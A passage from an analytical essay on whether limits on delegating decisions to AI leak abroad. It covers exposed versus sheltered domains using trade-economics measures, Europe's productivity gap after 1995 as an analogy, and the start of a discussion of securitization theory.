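In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern examined the policy's effect on American science. They counted later papers that cited the field's founding discoveries, and compared American with foreign authors before and after the policy. Their benchmark was RNA interference, another field that took off in 1998 but faced no such limit. American stem cell research fell 35% to 40% below its expected level. Most of the gap appeared between 2001 and 2003, and it narrowed as scientists at leading American universities and those working with foreign partners produced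 more research.

This shortfall is not a leakage rate, because some of the missing research may not have happened anywhere. Comparing American with foreign output also makes leakage hard to detect. Suppose that each side would have published 100 papers without the policy:

| | American papers | Foreign papers | American output relative to foreign | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No research moves abroad** | 67 | 100 | 67% | 0 |
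| **All the lost research moves abroad** | 80 | 120 | 67% | 1 |

In both cases, American research ends up a third behind foreign research. In the second, foreign scientists take up all the lost work, so the gap is larger than the fall in American research, and the world total doesn't change. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need a benchmark that the policy couldn't affect.

The recovery may also include some leakage. If an American wrote a paper with a British partner who did the restricted work in Britain, the paper could count as American even though the experiments had moved. In 2004 Californian voters also approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, which partly offset the federal limit without sending any work abroad.

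### Why limits on buildings do not limit delegation

Most of the evidence about AI concerns data centres, and a limit on data centres, like Holyoke's ban, is not a limit on delegation. During Singapore's pause, its banks and ministries could still delegate decisions to software running in existing data centres at home or in new ones in Johor.

Building bans could make computing scarcer and more expensive for buyers everywhere, and so indirectly reduce delegation. If delays in the US raised prices, a company in Seoul might cut its use of AI as much as one beside the blocked site. Local bans could slow AI worldwide if the lost capacity were not built elsewhere, but Barkin's audit suggests that they have so far delayed too little capacity to have much effect.

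Italy's authority restricted the use of only one company's product, and it did so to protect personal data. Measuring how much delegation moves elsewhere requires a rule about who makes a decision.

The bans on AI therapy offer a good opportunity to measure how much restricted activity moves elsewhere, because seven US states had adopted them by November 2026, but not all at the same time. Researchers would need records from therapy apps and general-purpose chatbots, sorted by conversation topic and the user's home state. They could then compare how use changed after each ban with how it changed over the same period in states without one.

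In an invented example, people in one state have 10,000 AI therapy conversations a month on specialised apps before a ban. The number grows by 10% in similar states without a ban, so this state would have reached 11,000. After the ban it has 1,000, which is 10,000 fewer than expected. But its residents also have 6,000 more such conversations with general-purpose chatbots than they would have had without the ban, so the net reduction at home is 4,000. The app companies shift their advertising to other states and gain 1,000 conversations there. The leakage rate is therefore 1,000 ÷ 4,000, or 0.25. A researcher who ignored the chatbots would overestimate the reduction at home by 6,000 conversations and calculate a leakage rate of 0.1.

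The states used to estimate the trend must not be the ones where the apps redirected their advertising. Otherwise, the comparison would have the same flaw as the one between American and foreign stem cell research.

Researchers would also have to check whether people were really making the decisions again. A therapist can approve an AI's treatment plan without reading it, and the decision will still be officially recorded as human. To test this, researchers could give therapists fictional cases with serious mistakes planted in some of the AI's plans. If the therapists approved most of the faulty plans, the law would have reduced delegation only in the official records.

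## Which decisions delegated to AI face foreign competition

Foreign competition puts far more pressure on some decisions than on others. Exposed domains are areas of decision-making that lose business or power to foreign rivals when a country restricts AI, and the rest are sheltered domains. Software is exposed because, if a law required Toronto companies to have people check every line of code, their customers could buy from Bangalore instead. Family courts are sheltered because parents in Toronto can't take a custody dispute to Bangalore to avoid a human judge.

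### A test for any decision

Four questions help to place a decision in one group or the other:

1. Can someone abroad supply the service?
2. Does the buyer care who or what made the decision?
3. Would a foreign rival gain income or power if this country abstained?
4. Does the law tie the decision to a place or a licence?

A decision faces foreign competition through trade if a foreign supplier can deliver it, the buyer doesn't mind AI and no law prevents the purchase. A decision that nobody could buy abroad can still be exposed to competition for power between states. For example, no government buys missile-launch decisions from a foreign supplier, but a rival that makes such decisions faster may win a war.

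A licensing rule can restrict who does a job without restricting where it is done. In the 2000s some American hospitals sent night-time scans to radiologists in Sydney, where it was daytime, but those radiologists still needed American licences. If the licensing rule were removed, a foreign company could sell the same readings produced by software alone.

The decision also sometimes affects someone other than the buyer. Someone claiming a disability benefit may care a great deal whether a person reads the file, but the treasury, which pays for the office, may care mainly about cost. The claimant can't choose another office, so voters have to insist on a human decision if they want one.

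### Which services can cross a border

Economists studied this problem in the 2000s, when they were worried about jobs moving to India. The Princeton economist Alan Blinder argued that a job's skill level mattered less than whether a worker could deliver the service electronically over a long distance with little loss of quality. *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2009) explains that, by this standard, data entry and computer programming can move abroad, but driving a taxi or arguing a case in court cannot. Blinder classed both call-centre operators and scientists as able to move, and both child-care workers and surgeons as unable to.

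Blinder ranked more than 800 occupations and estimated that between 22% and 29% of American jobs were or would become potentially offshorable within a decade or two. He did not predict how many would leave. Simanaitis (2019), in *Offshored?*, notes that the job market did not change in all the ways the research suggested, and points to a reassessment by Adam Ozimek, then chief economist at the freelancing company Upwork. Ozimek attributed this to the fact that the technology that lets a company hire in Bangalore also lets it hire remote workers in Ohio. A service that can move abroad may therefore stay in the country for a long time.

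Jensen and Kletzer (2010), in *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*, looked for a less subjective measure of which services can be traded internationally. They inferred that a service which one American region sells to another could probably cross a national border too. Insurers, for example, can cluster in Hartford because they sell to customers far away, whereas day-care centres spread out with the population because people everywhere need day care.

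They measured clustering with a Gini coefficient, which compares where a service's workers are with where the demand for it is:

G = |1 − Σ (Yᵢ₋₁ + Yᵢ)(Dᵢ − Dᵢ₋₁)|

Y and D are running totals of the regions' shares of workers and of demand, starting with the region that has the fewest workers. Suppose two regions each account for half the demand. G is 0 if the workers are split evenly, 0.1 if they are split 40:60, and 0.3 if they are split 20:80. Jensen and Kletzer treated anything below 0.1 as non-tradable and anything at or above 0.3 as highly concentrated.

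A study using the 2000 census found that software publishing, securities trading and scientific research were highly concentrated. Schools, hospitals, courts, police forces and welfare offices scored below 0.1 on its measure of concentration, as did the occupations of about 72% of American workers.

Geographic clustering does not always mean that work can be traded, as Jensen and Kletzer acknowledge. Manicurists are concentrated in big cities but don't export their services. The armed forces are also highly concentrated, but national security makes a government unlikely to send their work abroad. The test therefore has to assess power separately from trade.

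Their second measure scored each occupation on eleven work activities. An occupation gained points for processing information and using computers, and lost points for caring for others, dealing with the public or inspecting equipment on site. The two measures put only 41% of occupations in the same class. By clustering, 93% of office and administrative workers looked non-tradable, because every town has offices, but the activity measure put 64% of them in the most tradable group. Nearly all education workers also looked non-tradable by clustering, but the activity measure put only 44% of them in the least tradable group.

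The activity score probably understates how exposed making decisions, solving problems and thinking creatively have become to foreign competition. It subtracts points for these activities on the assumption that they are harder to send abroad, but an AI system can now do much of this work from a data centre anywhere.

### How AI makes more services tradable

Language used to protect many local services from foreign competition. When eBay introduced an early AI feature that translated its listings, exports rose by 17.5%, according to research that Fortune (2026) describes. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that the same thing may now be happening with labour. A helpline in Manila could soon serve callers in Polish or Finnish as easily as in English.

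Employers seem to adopt AI first in services that can be traded across borders. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) compares American firms' share of remote jobs in 2021–22 with whether they mentioned generative AI in later hiring, up to September 2024. Remote work is a reasonable stand-in for tradability, since a job that can be done from home could often be done from another country. Mentions were most common in remote jobs for interpreters and translators (20%) and technical writers (16%).

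A firm whose remote share was ten percentage points higher was about 0.8 points more likely to mention generative AI at all. The estimate rises to about 9.5 points in an analysis that tries to isolate the effect of remote work using pre-pandemic differences between local labour markets. The large gap between these estimates makes the size of the effect very uncertain. A firm can also hire people to work with AI without delegating decisions to it.

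If the pattern holds, brakes are less likely to work in exposed domains, because the decisions that firms most want to delegate are the ones their foreign rivals can most easily supply. In sheltered domains, people may keep making the decisions for longer, even without a law.

### Applying the test

| Decision | Can it come from abroad? | Does the buyer care who decides? | What would a rival gain? | Legal tie | Result |
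|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and intelligence | Equipment can, command can't | Commanders want speed and accuracy | Power | A country's own government decides | Exposed through power |
| Frontier AI research | Yes | Users want the best model | Income and power | Few | Exposed through trade and power |
| Financial trading | Yes | Investors want returns | Income | Licences, but many countries offer them | Exposed through trade |
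| Software | Yes | Rarely | Income | Almost none | Exposed through trade |
| Customer service | Yes | Some callers want a person | Income | Few | Exposed through trade |
| Court judgments | No | The parties usually do | Little | Only the country's courts can rule | Sheltered |
| Welfare claims | Software can, the ruling can't | Claimants may, but the treasury pays | Little | Only the agency can rule | Sheltered, but under budget pressure |
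| Policing | Analysis can, an arrest can't | Suspects and victims often do | Little | Only officers hold the powers | Sheltered |
| School teaching | Online lessons can | Many parents do | A more skilled workforce, after many years | Attendance and certification rules | Mostly sheltered |
| Medical licensing | No | Patients rely on the check | Little | Only the licensing body can decide | Sheltered |
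| Local transport | Driving software can, a ride can't | Many passengers don't | Income from selling vehicles elsewhere | Permits to use the roads | Rides sheltered, vehicle design exposed |

Governments can claim military necessity for decisions that have little to do with war. Even when a decision does concern weapons, a rival's lead may not last. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that weapons developed in one country have always spread quickly to others with the means to build them, and that AI capabilities will spread even faster. But a country could still be attacked before it catches up.

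Customer service has faced foreign competition for decades, and the work can now also be lost to AI. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, put global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen from a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in no other quarter since 2009. Moving jobs from Ohio to Manila would not shrink the global total. Software has probably taken over some of the calls, though the timing alone can't prove it.

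Yet in the Philippines the wider outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). A rich country that banned AI from its helplines could therefore lose the work to people abroad as well as to software. To keep the work at home, it would have to restrict sending calls abroad as well as using AI, unless customers would pay more for a local person.

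### School bans and driverless taxis

On September 2, 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted AI. New York City banned AI tools for students through eighth grade and allowed a limited set for high schools. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, reports that the ban covers nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of the city's public school students. Los Angeles barred all of its estimated 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for a year.

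No foreign school system is competing for those students. But the same two districts had banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and January 2023, and both were backing away within nine months. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that by May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" its potential. Even where there is no foreign competition, officials can give up a brake simply because they change their minds. Parents and teachers have organised since then, and Mills Rodrigo expects them to resist another reversal.

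The bans limit the work that students give to AI, but New York puts few restrictions on staff, so a teacher there might still let software plan lessons or suggest grades. A parent who wants a person to decide whether a child repeats a year would need a different rule.

Driverless taxis are sheltered from foreign competition because a car must be in San Francisco to carry a passenger there, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides which cars may drive themselves on the state's roads. The department's November order against Waymo followed restrictions it had imposed after similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026).

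Waymo's freeway driving did not move to other states after the order. The company operates in 15 American cities, and Paoletto reports that it temporarily restricted freeway trips in its other markets too, to evaluate its performance. If the California order caused those wider restrictions, the leakage rate was negative, but the incidents themselves may have prompted the cuts both in California and elsewhere.

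The design of self-driving cars is more exposed to foreign competition than the rides are. While Waymo is off the freeways, a Chinese developer can keep gaining experience in its own cities and may later sell a better vehicle in Dubai or London. California gives up some of its advantage in developing these cars when it protects its road workers, but it can still decide who drives on its own roads.

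### How competition reaches sheltered services

Courts and schools depend on taxes, and much of that revenue comes from businesses that face foreign rivals. Suppose a country collects $200 billion a year, a quarter of it from exposed industries. If limits on AI leave those industries a tenth smaller than they would have been, the government loses $5 billion. If it refuses to cut pensions and defence, which take half the budget, it must cut everything else by 5%. A minister might then propose that software decide welfare claims to save money, even though no foreign company competes for that work.

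The country in the same example could address this by letting its exporters use AI freely and spending some of the proceeds on human judges and caseworkers, if it managed to tax companies that can move abroad.

Prosperity also creates pressure to delegate decisions to AI. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's time, but their wages have to keep up with those in industries that have become more productive. A custody hearing that takes a judge a whole day will likewise look increasingly expensive compared with software that gets cheaper every year. A country that grows rich from AI can afford the judge, but its voters may need persuading that the hearing is worth the price.

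Individuals can also bypass their own institutions' rules. LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports that Los Angeles enforces its ban with software on school laptops and tablets, which doesn't cover students' own phones. Klein (2026) argues in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that turning generative AI off across a whole district is very difficult, and perhaps impossible. Even under a national ban on chatbots, students could still use foreign ones or run a model that someone had already downloaded.

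How much delegating to AI matters depends on who delegates. When a student has a chatbot write an essay, the teacher still decides the grade. But a judge who privately asks a foreign chatbot how to rule and then signs its answer has delegated the judgment itself, as has a therapist who approves an AI's treatment plan without reading it.

### Whether races stay within sectors

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that countries have less to fear from competition than talk of an AI race implies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that races happen within particular sectors and that regulators can address them there. In American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining, dangerous operators once undercut careful ones because workers and customers bore the cost of accidents. These races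 ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost.

They see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo was the most cautious of the four companies they compared and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. On this account, the power to revoke a licence keeps companies careful even when regulators seldom use it. California's order shows that regulators can still use this power against the most careful company when its cars become dangerous.

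Narayanan and Kapoor add that the harm from careless adoption falls mostly on the country that allowed it. A government that lets unreliable AI into its hospitals harms its own patients, so other governments have no obvious reason to copy it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to nuclear power, which never produced an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons.

This is convincing for most of the sheltered rows in the table, but Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, and this part of their essay is about accidents. A trading firm that replaces its staff with reliable software gains business without causing an accident, which gives its foreign rivals a reason to do the same. They also acknowledge that a government might accept less safety at home to help its AI industry win abroad, although they saw no sign of this in how countries were adopting AI.

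General-purpose systems make the boundaries between sectors less useful. The same model can write code for an exporter and assess welfare claims. Competition in the exposed sector funds improvements to the model, which then becomes cheaper for the sheltered sector to use and harder to refuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a related objection about safety from the American journalist Derek Thompson. He expects AI to become dangerous in many new domains quickly, and thinks this could justify government limits on which models companies may sell.

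Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such limits would gain a few months at most, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones. They would rather strengthen the possible targets of attacks, for instance by helping hospitals find weaknesses in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures don't prevent an agency from choosing to hand its decisions to AI. A rule about who must decide could prevent that, and a sector regulator can write one regardless of which model the agency uses.

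Noticing the harm is the harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can trace a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute the damage and regulators have been slow. A gradual loss of human influence over welfare offices or schools would be more like the social media case. Sector regulation might therefore work well against a race that causes accidents but poorly against one that leaves people with fewer and fewer decisions to make.

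### How large the sheltered share is

Jensen and Kletzer's clustering measure puts about 72% of American workers in non-tradable occupations, and Blinder's range implies 71% to 78%. Both estimates depend on where the researchers set the cut-off between tradable and non-tradable occupations. Jensen and Kletzer describe their activity score as only a ranking, and they set its cut-offs so that each class held about a third of the occupations.

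Other methods also suggest that the exposed share is important. In *The tradability of services*, Gervais and Jensen (2019) estimated trade costs for 969 American industries. They found that services cost more to trade on average, but that these costs varied widely. In a 2013 version of the paper, they calculated that counting tradable services nearly doubled the American economy's international exposure.

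All these figures describe an economy before modern AI. They count workers or output, and a count of decisions could look quite different. Because lawyers cluster in big cities, 96% of legal workers appear tradable, even though only a local court can rule on a local custody case. Military commanders are a tiny share of the workforce, but a country's survival may depend on their decisions.

Researchers would also need to know how much tradable work AI can take over, which they can't work out from separate totals for tradable work and work AI can do. Suppose foreign suppliers could make 30% of a country's decisions and AI could make 40%. The share both could make would be 30% if AI could make all the tradable decisions, 12% if the two groups were statistically independent, and zero if they didn't overlap.

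In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) are building an open index of what AI agents could take over, by occupation and country. Its data could be combined with measures of tradability. They registered their plan on October 21, 2026, and will keep the registration closed until January 31, 2027.

Combining data on AI exposure with data on tradability requires checking that the two are independent. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), for example, classifies work as not exposed to AI if it involves hands-on care, much face-to-face contact or decisions that require a credential. Jobs with those features are also the hardest to trade, so a measure like this would make the overlap between exposed and tradable jobs look large by definition.

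The most direct evidence would come from countries that restrict AI in several sectors at once. If foreign suppliers gained sales in software and customer service but not in schools or courts, the test would have classified those decisions correctly. But if schools and courts began to delegate more decisions to AI a few years later, after tax revenue fell, much of the share classified as sheltered would have been exposed to foreign competition all along.

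## What slower adoption cost Europe after 1995

From the mid-1990s, American companies gained far more from computers than European ones did. Economists have studied the consequences for two decades, making this the best-documented case of rich democracies falling behind in the use of a major technology. It gives a rough idea of what a country might lose by adopting AI more slowly than its rivals.

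### Output per hour

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Western Europe had been catching up with the US on this measure since 1945. Van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer (2008), in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States*, compared the US with the EU-15, the fifteen countries that made up the EU before it expanded eastwards in 2004. Output per hour grew at these annual rates:

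| | 1973–1995 | 1995–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| **EU-15** | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| **United States** | 1.2% | 2.3% |

A gap of 0.8 percentage points is hard to notice in a single year, but it compounds. Over the eleven years to 2006:

United States: 1.023¹¹ = 1.284

EU-15: 1.015¹¹ = 1.178

1.284 ÷ 1.178 = 1.09

The US therefore gained about 9% on Europe, although European output per hour still rose by 18%.

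Some of Europe's slowdown had a welcome cause. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, note that labour market reforms brought less skilled people into work, which lowers average productivity even if no individual worker's falls. They add that most analysts still find a substantial gap after allowing for this.

### Where the difference arose

Growth accounting divides productivity growth among its sources:

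growth in output per hour = (labour's share × growth in skills) + (IT's share × growth in IT capital per hour) + (other capital's share × growth in other capital per hour) + residual

Each share is the part of total income that goes to workers or to the owners of that kind of capital. The method assumes that firms buy computers until the last one earns only what it costs, so IT's share of income approximates the percentage by which output rises when IT capital grows by 1%. If IT's share is 5% and IT capital per hour grows by 20% a year, IT contributes 0.05 × 20, or one percentage point, to annual growth in output per hour. The residual, called total factor productivity, covers everything else, including better organisation, new ideas and errors in the data.

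Van Ark and colleagues applied this to the market economy, which leaves out public services such as schools and hospitals. Their European figures cover ten countries. For 1995 to 2004, in percentage points a year, they found:

| Source of growth | EU | US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' skills | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| IT capital per hour | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
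| Residual | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| **Output per hour** | **1.5** | **3.0** | **1.5** |

Heavier American investment in IT accounts for a third of the difference, and most of the rest is in the residual. The US also had a larger computer and software industry, but trade, finance and business services mattered more. Mc Morrow, Röger and Turrini (2008), economists at the European Commission, likewise traced most of the gap in efficiency to a few industries, chiefly retail, wholesale and the manufacture of IT equipment. Europe did better in several network utilities.

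A supermarket chain that installs scanners knows each evening what it has sold, but it saves little until it reorganises its warehouses and deliveries around that information. Reorganising raises the residual in growth accounting, because the chain produces more with the same staff and computers, but growth accounting can't explain why American chains reorganised sooner. Some of the measured gain may also not have been real. Bloom and colleagues left finance out of their study because the 2008 crisis had cast doubt on the sector's productivity figures.

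### American-owned firms under British rules

If European regulation was the main obstacle, American companies in Europe should have struggled with computers too. Bloom and colleagues tested this with records from 1995 to 2003 on more than 11,000 British workplaces, all operating under the same laws. American companies owned about 8% of them, and other foreign multinationals owned 31%.

In industries that used IT intensively, such as retail and wholesale, doubling a workplace's IT capital was associated with 4.9% higher productivity if its owner was American and 1.2% if not. In the remaining industries, ownership made no significant difference.

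Bloom and colleagues used workplaces that changed hands to test whether American firms had simply bought British workplaces that already used computers well. Before the takeover, the workplaces that Americans later bought got no more from their IT than the others that changed hands. An advantage appeared two to three years after the takeover, about as long as a new owner might need to reorganise the business. But the sample had only 261 observations from before a takeover, and the change in the American advantage was significant only at the 10% level.

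The same estimates suggest that this contributed half of the gap between the US and Europe, provided that firms in America have the same advantage as American-owned firms in Britain. IT capital was growing by about 22% a year, and American owners got an extra return of 3.7%, which gives 0.22 × 3.7, or about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. IT-intensive industries employed about half the workforce, so the whole economy would gain about 0.4 points.

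Bloom and colleagues looked for the source of the advantage in data on 720 firms in seven European countries. Interviewers had scored each firm on how it hired, promoted and rewarded people and how it dealt with poor performers. American-owned firms scored higher, and firms with high scores got more from their computers. Once the analysis accounted for these scores, American ownership no longer made a significant difference to the return on IT.

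British law, then, did not stop a well-organised firm from using computers productively. But Britain had some of the lightest employment rules in Europe, so stricter rules elsewhere may still have mattered. A firm can more easily score well on dealing with poor performers where the law lets it dismiss them. Bloom and colleagues conclude that local labour rules influence management but do not fully determine it. In their comparison of twelve countries, German firms had the second-highest average score, despite Germany's strict employment law.

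### What regulation contributed

British planning rules come closer to a democratic brake. In 1996 the government made it harder to open large shops outside town centres. Jonathan Haskel and Raffaella Sadun found that retail chains responded by moving towards smaller shops. They estimated that this reduced the growth of retail efficiency by about 0.4 percentage points a year, or about 40% of the industry's slowdown after 1995. People who wanted to keep their local high street may have thought the slower growth was worth accepting, though few would have known how large the effect was.

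Employment rules also seem to have mattered. In a 2004 study of 13 industrial countries, Christopher Gust and Jaime Marquez found that those with more burdensome regulation, especially of hiring and firing, adopted IT more slowly. A 2009 study by Andrea Bassanini and two colleagues compared industries across OECD countries and found that strict dismissal rules reduced productivity growth mainly in industries where firms would otherwise have laid people off often.

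Southern Europe did worst, and researchers have put more of the blame on management there. In Italy, productivity almost stopped growing in the mid-1990s. Bruno Pellegrino and Luigi Zingales found no evidence that protective labour laws or inefficient government had caused the slowdown. They blamed firms' failure to exploit IT, which they traced largely to owners who chose and rewarded managers for loyalty or family ties. Fabiano Schivardi and Tom Schmitz built a model in which bad management lowers the return on computers. The model accounts for 35% of the productivity ground Italy lost to Germany between 1995 and 2008, 47% of Spain's loss and 81% of Portugal's.

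The 9% therefore probably overstates what Europe's rules cost it, because many firms would still have used their computers badly even if governments had repealed all the rules in 1995.

### The gap after 2000

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the European Commission a report on why Europe had fallen behind. *The future of European competitiveness* puts EU output per hour at 22% of the American level in 1945, 95% in 1995 and below 80% by the early 2020s. Draghi blames the decline after 1995 on Europe's failure to profit from the internet, both in creating technology companies and in spreading digital technology through the rest of the economy.

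These figures depend heavily on the main IT industries. Without them, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the US and 0.6% in ten EU countries from 2000 to 2019, though Europe's grew faster from 2013 to 2019. Draghi thinks the gap over the whole period would roughly disappear if the data covered all 27 EU members. But leaving out the IT industries may understate the effect of IT, because American finance and professional services also gained from using it.

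Retail and wholesale, which produced much of the gap before 2004, had become European strengths. Draghi attributes this to catching up, as European shops adopted the online selling, stock-control systems and digital payments that American shops had introduced a decade earlier. Europe had lost ten years of gains in these industries, but it could still copy the methods later. Shops also face little foreign competition, so a slow chain in Lyon didn't lose customers to a faster one in Ohio, though its customers paid higher prices because of the delay.

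Europe has found it much harder to recover in technology itself. Three American companies hold over 65% of the European cloud-computing market, and the largest European provider has 2%. Draghi thinks Europe has probably lost some digital industries, because the leading companies keep investing heavily and become cheaper as they grow. European Commission economists Nikolov, Simons and colleagues (2026) also point to Europe's low investment in intangible capital, such as software and research. Bruegel's *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024) lists the high cost of complying with regulation as a further cause.

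### Whether the gap is still growing

The economist Paul Krugman doubts that Europe has fallen further behind the US. In *Europe Versus America* (2026), he compares output per hour in the euro area and the US. The euro area's output per hour declines relative to the US at constant prices, which value every year's output at the prices of one chosen year, but there is no trend at current prices adjusted for the cost of living in each place.

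An invented example shows how both can be true. At first, an hour's work in Europe produces 100 units of ordinary goods, and an hour's work in America produces 90 units of ordinary goods and 10 of computing. Every unit costs $1, so both hours are worth $100. Twenty years later, an hour's work in America produces 20 units of computing instead of 10, but the price of computing has halved. Nothing else has changed.

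| | Europe | US | Europe as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At first, in the prices of the time** | $100 | $100 | 100% |
| **Later, in the original prices** | $100 | $110 | 91% |
| **Later, in the prices of the time** | $100 | $100 | 100% |

America now produces more, so the constant-price comparison shows Europe falling behind. But an hour's output still buys the same things in either place, because Europeans can also buy computing at half price. Krugman explains the real figures this way, pointing to America's larger share of high-tech goods whose prices keep falling. He also objects that a constant-price comparison can value early output at prices from two decades later. In the example, the later prices would value the first American hour at $95, putting Europe ahead when the two were equal.

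Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano (2026), in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, reply that Krugman uses the wrong measure and that the right one shows a growing gap. In the version for the newsletter Silicon Continent, they discuss a finding that IT makes up about 8% of American private output but produced about 45% of productivity growth since 1988. IT output is especially hard to measure because prices fall sharply while quality improves. The choice of measure matters within Europe too. *Purchasing Power Parities or National Deflators* (2026) finds that Italy's record against France and Germany from 2005 to 2023 looks better when adjusted for the cost of living than when adjusted by each country's own price index.

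Other comparisons also favour Europe. The American economist Dean Baker cites University of Groningen estimates that value the same goods at the same prices everywhere. They show that Europe's position has hardly changed in three decades. Bruegel's *The European Union's remarkable growth performance relative to the United States* finds that the 27 EU members have gained on the US since 2005 in output per worker and per hour. That average includes countries such as Poland and Romania, which started far behind and grew quickly, so it is a poor guide to how France or Italy performed. The OECD points out that output per hour can also overstate Europe's productivity, because multinationals book large profits in Ireland.

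Europeans also work fewer hours than Americans, partly because they have longer holidays. Draghi puts the gap in output per person at 34% and attributes about 70% of it to lower productivity. The rest reflects how much people work, and many Europeans would not consider their longer holidays a loss.

Krugman's measure is better for judging what people can afford, but a constant-price comparison is more useful for judging power. If a country makes twice as many chips at half the price, their total value is unchanged, but its army can have twice as many. The direct savings from cheaper technology also go only to those who use it. A country that kept AI out of its welfare offices would save nothing there as AI became cheaper, though it could still import cheaper goods made with AI elsewhere.

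The dispute is unsettled, but it already has consequences for European rules. In *A competitive EU*, the workers' group of the EESC, an EU advisory body, warns that two years of policy may rest on a "statistical gimmick" and that the resulting drive to simplify rules could damage social and environmental protection. If the group is right, fear of falling behind has led the EU to weaken rules that were not holding it back.

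### From computers to AI

Europe did not choose to adopt computers slowly. In 2000 its leaders promised to make the EU the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy within ten years, and they failed. But voters may want to slow the adoption of AI. Draghi cites a survey in which almost 70% of respondents favoured government restrictions on AI to protect jobs. Slowing AI deliberately could cost less than Europe's unintended delay with computers, because voters can limit the restrictions to domains sheltered from international competition, such as courts and welfare offices.

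Europeans remained prosperous and kept their elections and works councils despite slow adoption. According to Draghi, eight of the ten countries with the strongest rule of law are EU members, and Europeans live longer than Americans and have more equal incomes. Europe's productivity loss was relative and built up over years, so its governments had time to respond.

Countries that are slow to adopt AI have probably lost little so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the effects of the data-centre boom. He found that the investment itself had raised American output by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, mainly because about three quarters of it went on imports. Including the rise in share prices, the total was about 0.6%. These figures measure extra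 spending and leave out any gain in productivity. Furman believes this gain has begun but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the rise disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

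Small gains from AI today don't rule out large ones later. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American surge began eight years later. In July 2026 Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to get large gains from AI. He said most had barely started, and some had become less productive because they were paying people to experiment with it. He thought firms would have much more to gain even if the models stopped improving, and the models are still improving quickly.

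Furman expects American productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. He rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Suppose a country that restrains AI continues to grow at 1.5% and gets none of the benefit:

| Leader's annual growth in output per hour | Leader's advantage after 5 years | After 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3%, as in the US from 1995 to 2006 | 4% | 9% |
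| 2.5%, as Furman expects | 5% | 11% |
| 10%, as some in Silicon Valley hope | 50% | 142% |

If Furman is right, complete abstention would cost about as much as Europe's slow use of computers did, and a brake on a quarter of the economy might cost less than 3% over the eleven years. At 10% a year, a five-year delay would leave the country much further behind than Europe ever fell. Its output per hour would still have grown by 18% after eleven years, as Europe's did. But if the leader spent the same share of its income on defence, it would have more than twice as much money for it, before counting any improvements AI made to its weapons.

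Europe did not have to worry that falling behind would endanger its security, because the United States, which was pulling ahead, was also its main protector. Draghi notes that American leadership let the EU largely keep economic policy separate from security and spend less on defence, with its spending still only a third of the American level. A country that falls behind a hostile neighbour has no such protection unless an ally provides it.

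## How national-security framing takes AI decisions out of ordinary politics

Governments that fear falling behind a hostile rival may stop weighing limits on AI against other goals and start treating those limits as a danger to the country. This is an example of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that officials can handle it by exceptional means, outside ordinary political bargaining. Securitization can undo a democratic brake on AI even if no firm moves abroad, because the people who would normally decide lose their say.

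### From a claim about survival to exceptional measures

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. In their account, governments ignore some issues, argue about others in ordinary politics, and treat a few as emergencies.

An issue becomes an emergency when a securitizing actor, usually a political leader or senior official, persuades an audience that something threatens a referent object, which is whatever people want to protect, such as a state or a way of life. The actor can then take measures that the audience would otherwise have rejected, such as acting in secret or suspending normal rights. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains that the 1998 book compares claiming a threat to making a promise or naming a ship, because the words perform an act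 as well as describing something.

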